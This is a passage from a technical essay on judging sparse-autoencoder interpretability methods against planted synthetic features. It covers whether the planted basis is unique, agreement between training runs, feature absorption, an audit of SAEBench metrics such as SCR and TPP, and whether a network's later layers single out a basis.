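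If a second generator produces the same distribution of activations from different features, the planted basis isn't unique, and no method that uses only the activations can reliably identify which features the experimenter planted. Failing to find such a generator doesn't prove that the basis is unique, and a statistical test that finds no difference between two samples doesn't prove that their distributions are the same. Proving uniqueness requires a theorem about the generator, such as those of Comon or of Eriksson and Koivunen.

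Features that always occur together are a good first place to look for equivalent decompositions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a reconstruction-based objective can't reliably separate them without further assumptions. Strict hierarchies and groups of features with a rotationally symmetric distribution are also worth checking. In larger benchmarks, two decompositions may be only approximately equivalent, as with the chains of features in SynthSAEBench. Enough data would then distinguish them, but the difference may affect an SAE's loss too little to change what it learns.

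### Comparing training runs

A language model has no oracle and no known generator, but one can always train an SAE twice. Song and colleagues propose measuring how well the atoms from separate runs agree, using the MCC on directions, and argue that this score can stand in for recovery of the true features. They tested the idea on planted data with TopK SAEs:

| Planted features | Latents | MCC with planted features | MCC between runs |
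|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

On activations from Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs reached an agreement of about 0.80. Agreement fell with feature frequency, from 0.96 for the most common group to 0.51 for the rarest. The 0.80 is somewhat inflated because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each design and chose the one with the highest agreement.

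Good recovery implies fairly good agreement between runs when the number of latents is right. If two atoms are each within 14 degrees of the same planted feature (a cosine of 0.97), they are within 28 degrees of each other, and their cosine is at least 0.88. With spare latents, recovery can be high while agreement is low, because unmatched atoms count toward the MCC between runs but not toward the MCC with the planted features. In the second row of the table, 80 atoms with an agreement of 0.95 and 80 others with 0.59 would give the observed 0.77.

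The two scores were also similar for the standard SAE in the smallest test. This only weakly supports the proposal, because both were close to what random dictionaries would score.

Song and colleagues explain TopK's success with a uniqueness theorem for sparse codes. The theorem guarantees a unique dictionary for some suitably chosen set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where d is the number of latents, k is the number active in each example, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. For 16 latents with three active, that is 940,800 examples. Their experiment used 50,000 random examples, so the theorem makes the result plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

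### Why runs can agree on absorbed features

The theorem does not cover data with nested features, where agreement between runs can be misleading. Two runs with different seeds start from different weights, but they share the data and the loss. If the loss is lowest at an absorbed solution, good training leads both runs to it. In the example above, both SAEs would return p and a. Their agreement would be 1, but their MCC with the planted p and c would be 0.85.

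Even a run that starts at the planted atoms can end up at the absorbed ones, because the loss falls all the way from the planted atoms to the absorbed ones. The run is then likely to stay there, because the absorbed pair meets Dorrell's condition and the planted pair does not. Better training can therefore make runs agree more with each other but recover the planted features less well.

Disagreement between runs is just as hard to interpret. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, interprets a mean cosine of about 0.35 between runs as evidence of different but equally valid decompositions. That interpretation would need evidence that the runs reached the same loss and L0, and that 0.35 is above the level of random dictionaries of the same size. Even equal losses would not prove it, because in Plascencia's experiment the final losses of 20 runs agreed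 to three decimal places, but none of the runs had recovered the planted features.

Comparing whole subspaces helps to distinguish equivalent decompositions from poor training. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) planted features that share a low-dimensional space. Separate runs recovered the same space but divided it into different latents. If the latents differ but the spaces agree, the runs probably recovered the same structure along different axes. If the spaces differ too, poor training becomes a more likely explanation.

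A stable average can also hide changes in individual features. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on planted data with three seeds. The planted features' average best cosine changed by at most 0.0054 across seeds, yet 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds and not with others.

The two researchers also derive certificates, which are conditions that guarantee a recovered feature stays recovered when the dictionary changes. If an atom of length 1 moves by a distance h, its cosine with any direction changes by at most h. A feature that scores 0.95 against a threshold of 0.90 therefore stays recovered if its atom moves by no more than 0.05. Atoms from separate runs are usually much further apart than that, since even a cosine of 0.97 between them corresponds to a distance of 0.24. The certificates were never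 wrong in tests, but they gave no useful guarantees from one seed to another. AI agents drafted the proofs, and no mathematician besides the two researchers has checked them.

A claim that an SAE recovered one particular planted feature therefore needs results from several seeds, even when the average score is stable.

### Judging other metrics by planted recovery

Some researchers use planted features to decide which other measurements to trust. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs on language models. Three of its metrics also work on synthetic data:

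- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to predict a label, such as a person's profession.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. It switches off the N latents most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the N latents that matter most to the classifier for one class, and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work.

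Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven L0 values. For comparison, he added two SAEs with random weights, one with its atoms shuffled, and an oracle with the 4,096 most frequent planted features and their exact coefficients. The labels in the tests were planted features or simple combinations of them, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active". He computed the rank correlation between each metric and two measures of planted recovery across the 35 trained SAEs.

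| Metric | Correlation with MCC on directions | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents, combinations | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

At the usual setting of N = 10, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets to be the most reliable metric he tested.

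The table also shows that a metric's result can depend on how planted recovery is measured. TPP with N = 500 looks good by MCC but bad by F1. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it follows either one, since they measure different things, but this makes the test easier to pass.

### What survives if the planted basis is not unique

If the planted basis isn't unique, the correlations aren't evidence about which SAEs describe the data better. An experimenter could plant whole chains such as "dog plus golden retriever" and produce nearly the same activations. The same 35 SAEs would then get different MCC and F1 scores, and perhaps a different ranking. Sparse probing might still correlate with MCC, because both would use the new labels. This correlation shows that sparse probing gives higher scores to latents that match whichever labels the experimenter chose.

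The finding that SCR ranks the oracle below SAEs that mix features is more robust. SCR's task is to remove one labelled attribute, and the oracle has a separate latent for each planted feature that defines the label. The ranking is therefore wrong by SCR's own standard, even if the data can be described another way.

Several other findings don't involve planted features. Chanin ran the TPP test with N = 10 five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, and the standard deviation was 39% of the average score. He also shuffled the atoms of another SAE for the same model, which plainly broke it. SCR fell from 0.21 to zero, as it should, but sparse probing accuracy stayed at 0.86 because probing uses only the encoder.

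The decline of SCR and TPP during training doesn't depend on a planted basis either. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and measured both metrics repeatedly during training. With N = 500, both fell for all four SAEs. With N = 10, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose for all four.

The metrics are to blame for this decline only if training makes an SAE better at what they are meant to measure. Absorption casts some doubt on this, because an SAE can lower its loss by giving up a clean latent for a general concept. But sparse probing, automated interpretability scores and one other test of whether latents separate concepts all improved during the same runs. The metrics are therefore the more likely cause, and SynthSAEBench is not the only evidence against them.

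The correlation between SCR at N = 10 and MCC also changed with the generator, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the benchmark. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are rough.

### The objection from meaning

A user of SAEs could reply that uniqueness and loss don't matter, because people train SAEs to find meaningful features and an SAE that misses them has failed, whatever its objective favours. Chanin similarly defines the quality of an SAE as how well its latent directions align with semantically meaningful features.

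This is a reasonable standard for a tool. Someone who wants to find every passage about dogs cannot use a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on golden retrievers, even if the dictionary is very sparse.

Planted features have no inherent meaning. They are random directions, and "dog" is a name the experimenter gave to one of them. The absorbed dictionary has equally clear names, "golden retriever" and "dog of another breed". If meaning to people is the standard, the natural test uses human labels on real models, as sparse probing does. But anyone who has labels can train a classifier directly on the activations, and on SynthSAEBench such classifiers did better than any of the SAEs. SAEs are attractive mainly because they might find features nobody has thought to label, and a test with known labels measures that only indirectly.

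The objection does affect what to do about a low score. If users want the parent feature and the loss favours absorption, more training won't help, and the objective has to change. Matryoshka SAEs are one attempt to change it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes another, a reweighted loss that reconstructs the planted coefficients more accurately when the features are not very sparse. A planted benchmark can usefully show whether such a change produces the kind of features its designer wanted, even if the data would also support other kinds.

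### The objection from later layers

Another reply is that a network's later layers also provide evidence. They use some directions and not others, which may single out one basis even when several fit the activations equally well.

A toy network can test this. Let the activations form a round Gaussian cloud in a plane, so that they have no preferred axes, and plant the features d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1). Suppose that the next layer computes

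ReLU(x · d₁)

For the activation (3, 4), the output is 3. Adding 1 along d₁ raises the output to 4, adding 1 along d₂ leaves it at 3, and adding 1 along either diagonal changes it by 0.71. Interventions can therefore identify the planted axes among all pairs of perpendicular axes, even though the activations alone contain no information about which pair was planted.

If the layer instead computes the length √(x₁² + x₂²), which is 5 for the same activation, rotating the activations never changes the output, so no pair of axes fits the computation better than another. The same is true of a layer that multiplies the activation by an invertible matrix, because rewriting the matrix for any other axes leaves the outputs unchanged. Whether the network determines a basis therefore depends on what its later layers compute.

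Even a layer that reads one axis does not fully determine the features if they need not be perpendicular. The dot product with (1, 0) gives the first coefficient, s₁, whether the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients s₁ and s₂, or (1, 1) and (0, 1), with coefficients s₁ and s₂ − s₁. The layer determines the value it reads and the direction it ignores, but not the direction that represents the first feature. A second layer that reads s₂ would determine that direction.

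For the parent and child, later layers could support either description:

| Direction the layer reads | Output for p | Output for p + c | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | Any dog |
| c | 0 | 1 | Golden retriever |
| p − c | 1 | 0 | Dog of another breed |

A network that reads p and c uses the planted features, while one that reads c and p − c uses the absorbed ones, since these outputs equal the activations of the absorbed latents up to scale. Gemma uses the planted kind when it relies on one "starts with S" direction even for the word "short". The weekday circles are closer to the layer that uses a whole plane. In a real layer, thousands of neurons each read their own direction, and these directions need not fit any single basis.

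Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information that matters for a language model's predictions, while unstable ones have little effect individually. This suggests that SAEs are most consistent on the parts of the activations the model relies on most. The finding doesn't show which axes the later layers use, because absorbed latents can also reappear across runs, and they carry the parent's information too.

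A benchmark author could add a later layer to the generator and plant the directions it reads. In the Gaussian example, the activations and the layer together would determine the axes. An SAE trained only on the activations still could not identify them, so its low score would reflect missing information. The benchmark would fairly test only methods that can also observe the layer's output or intervene on the activations.
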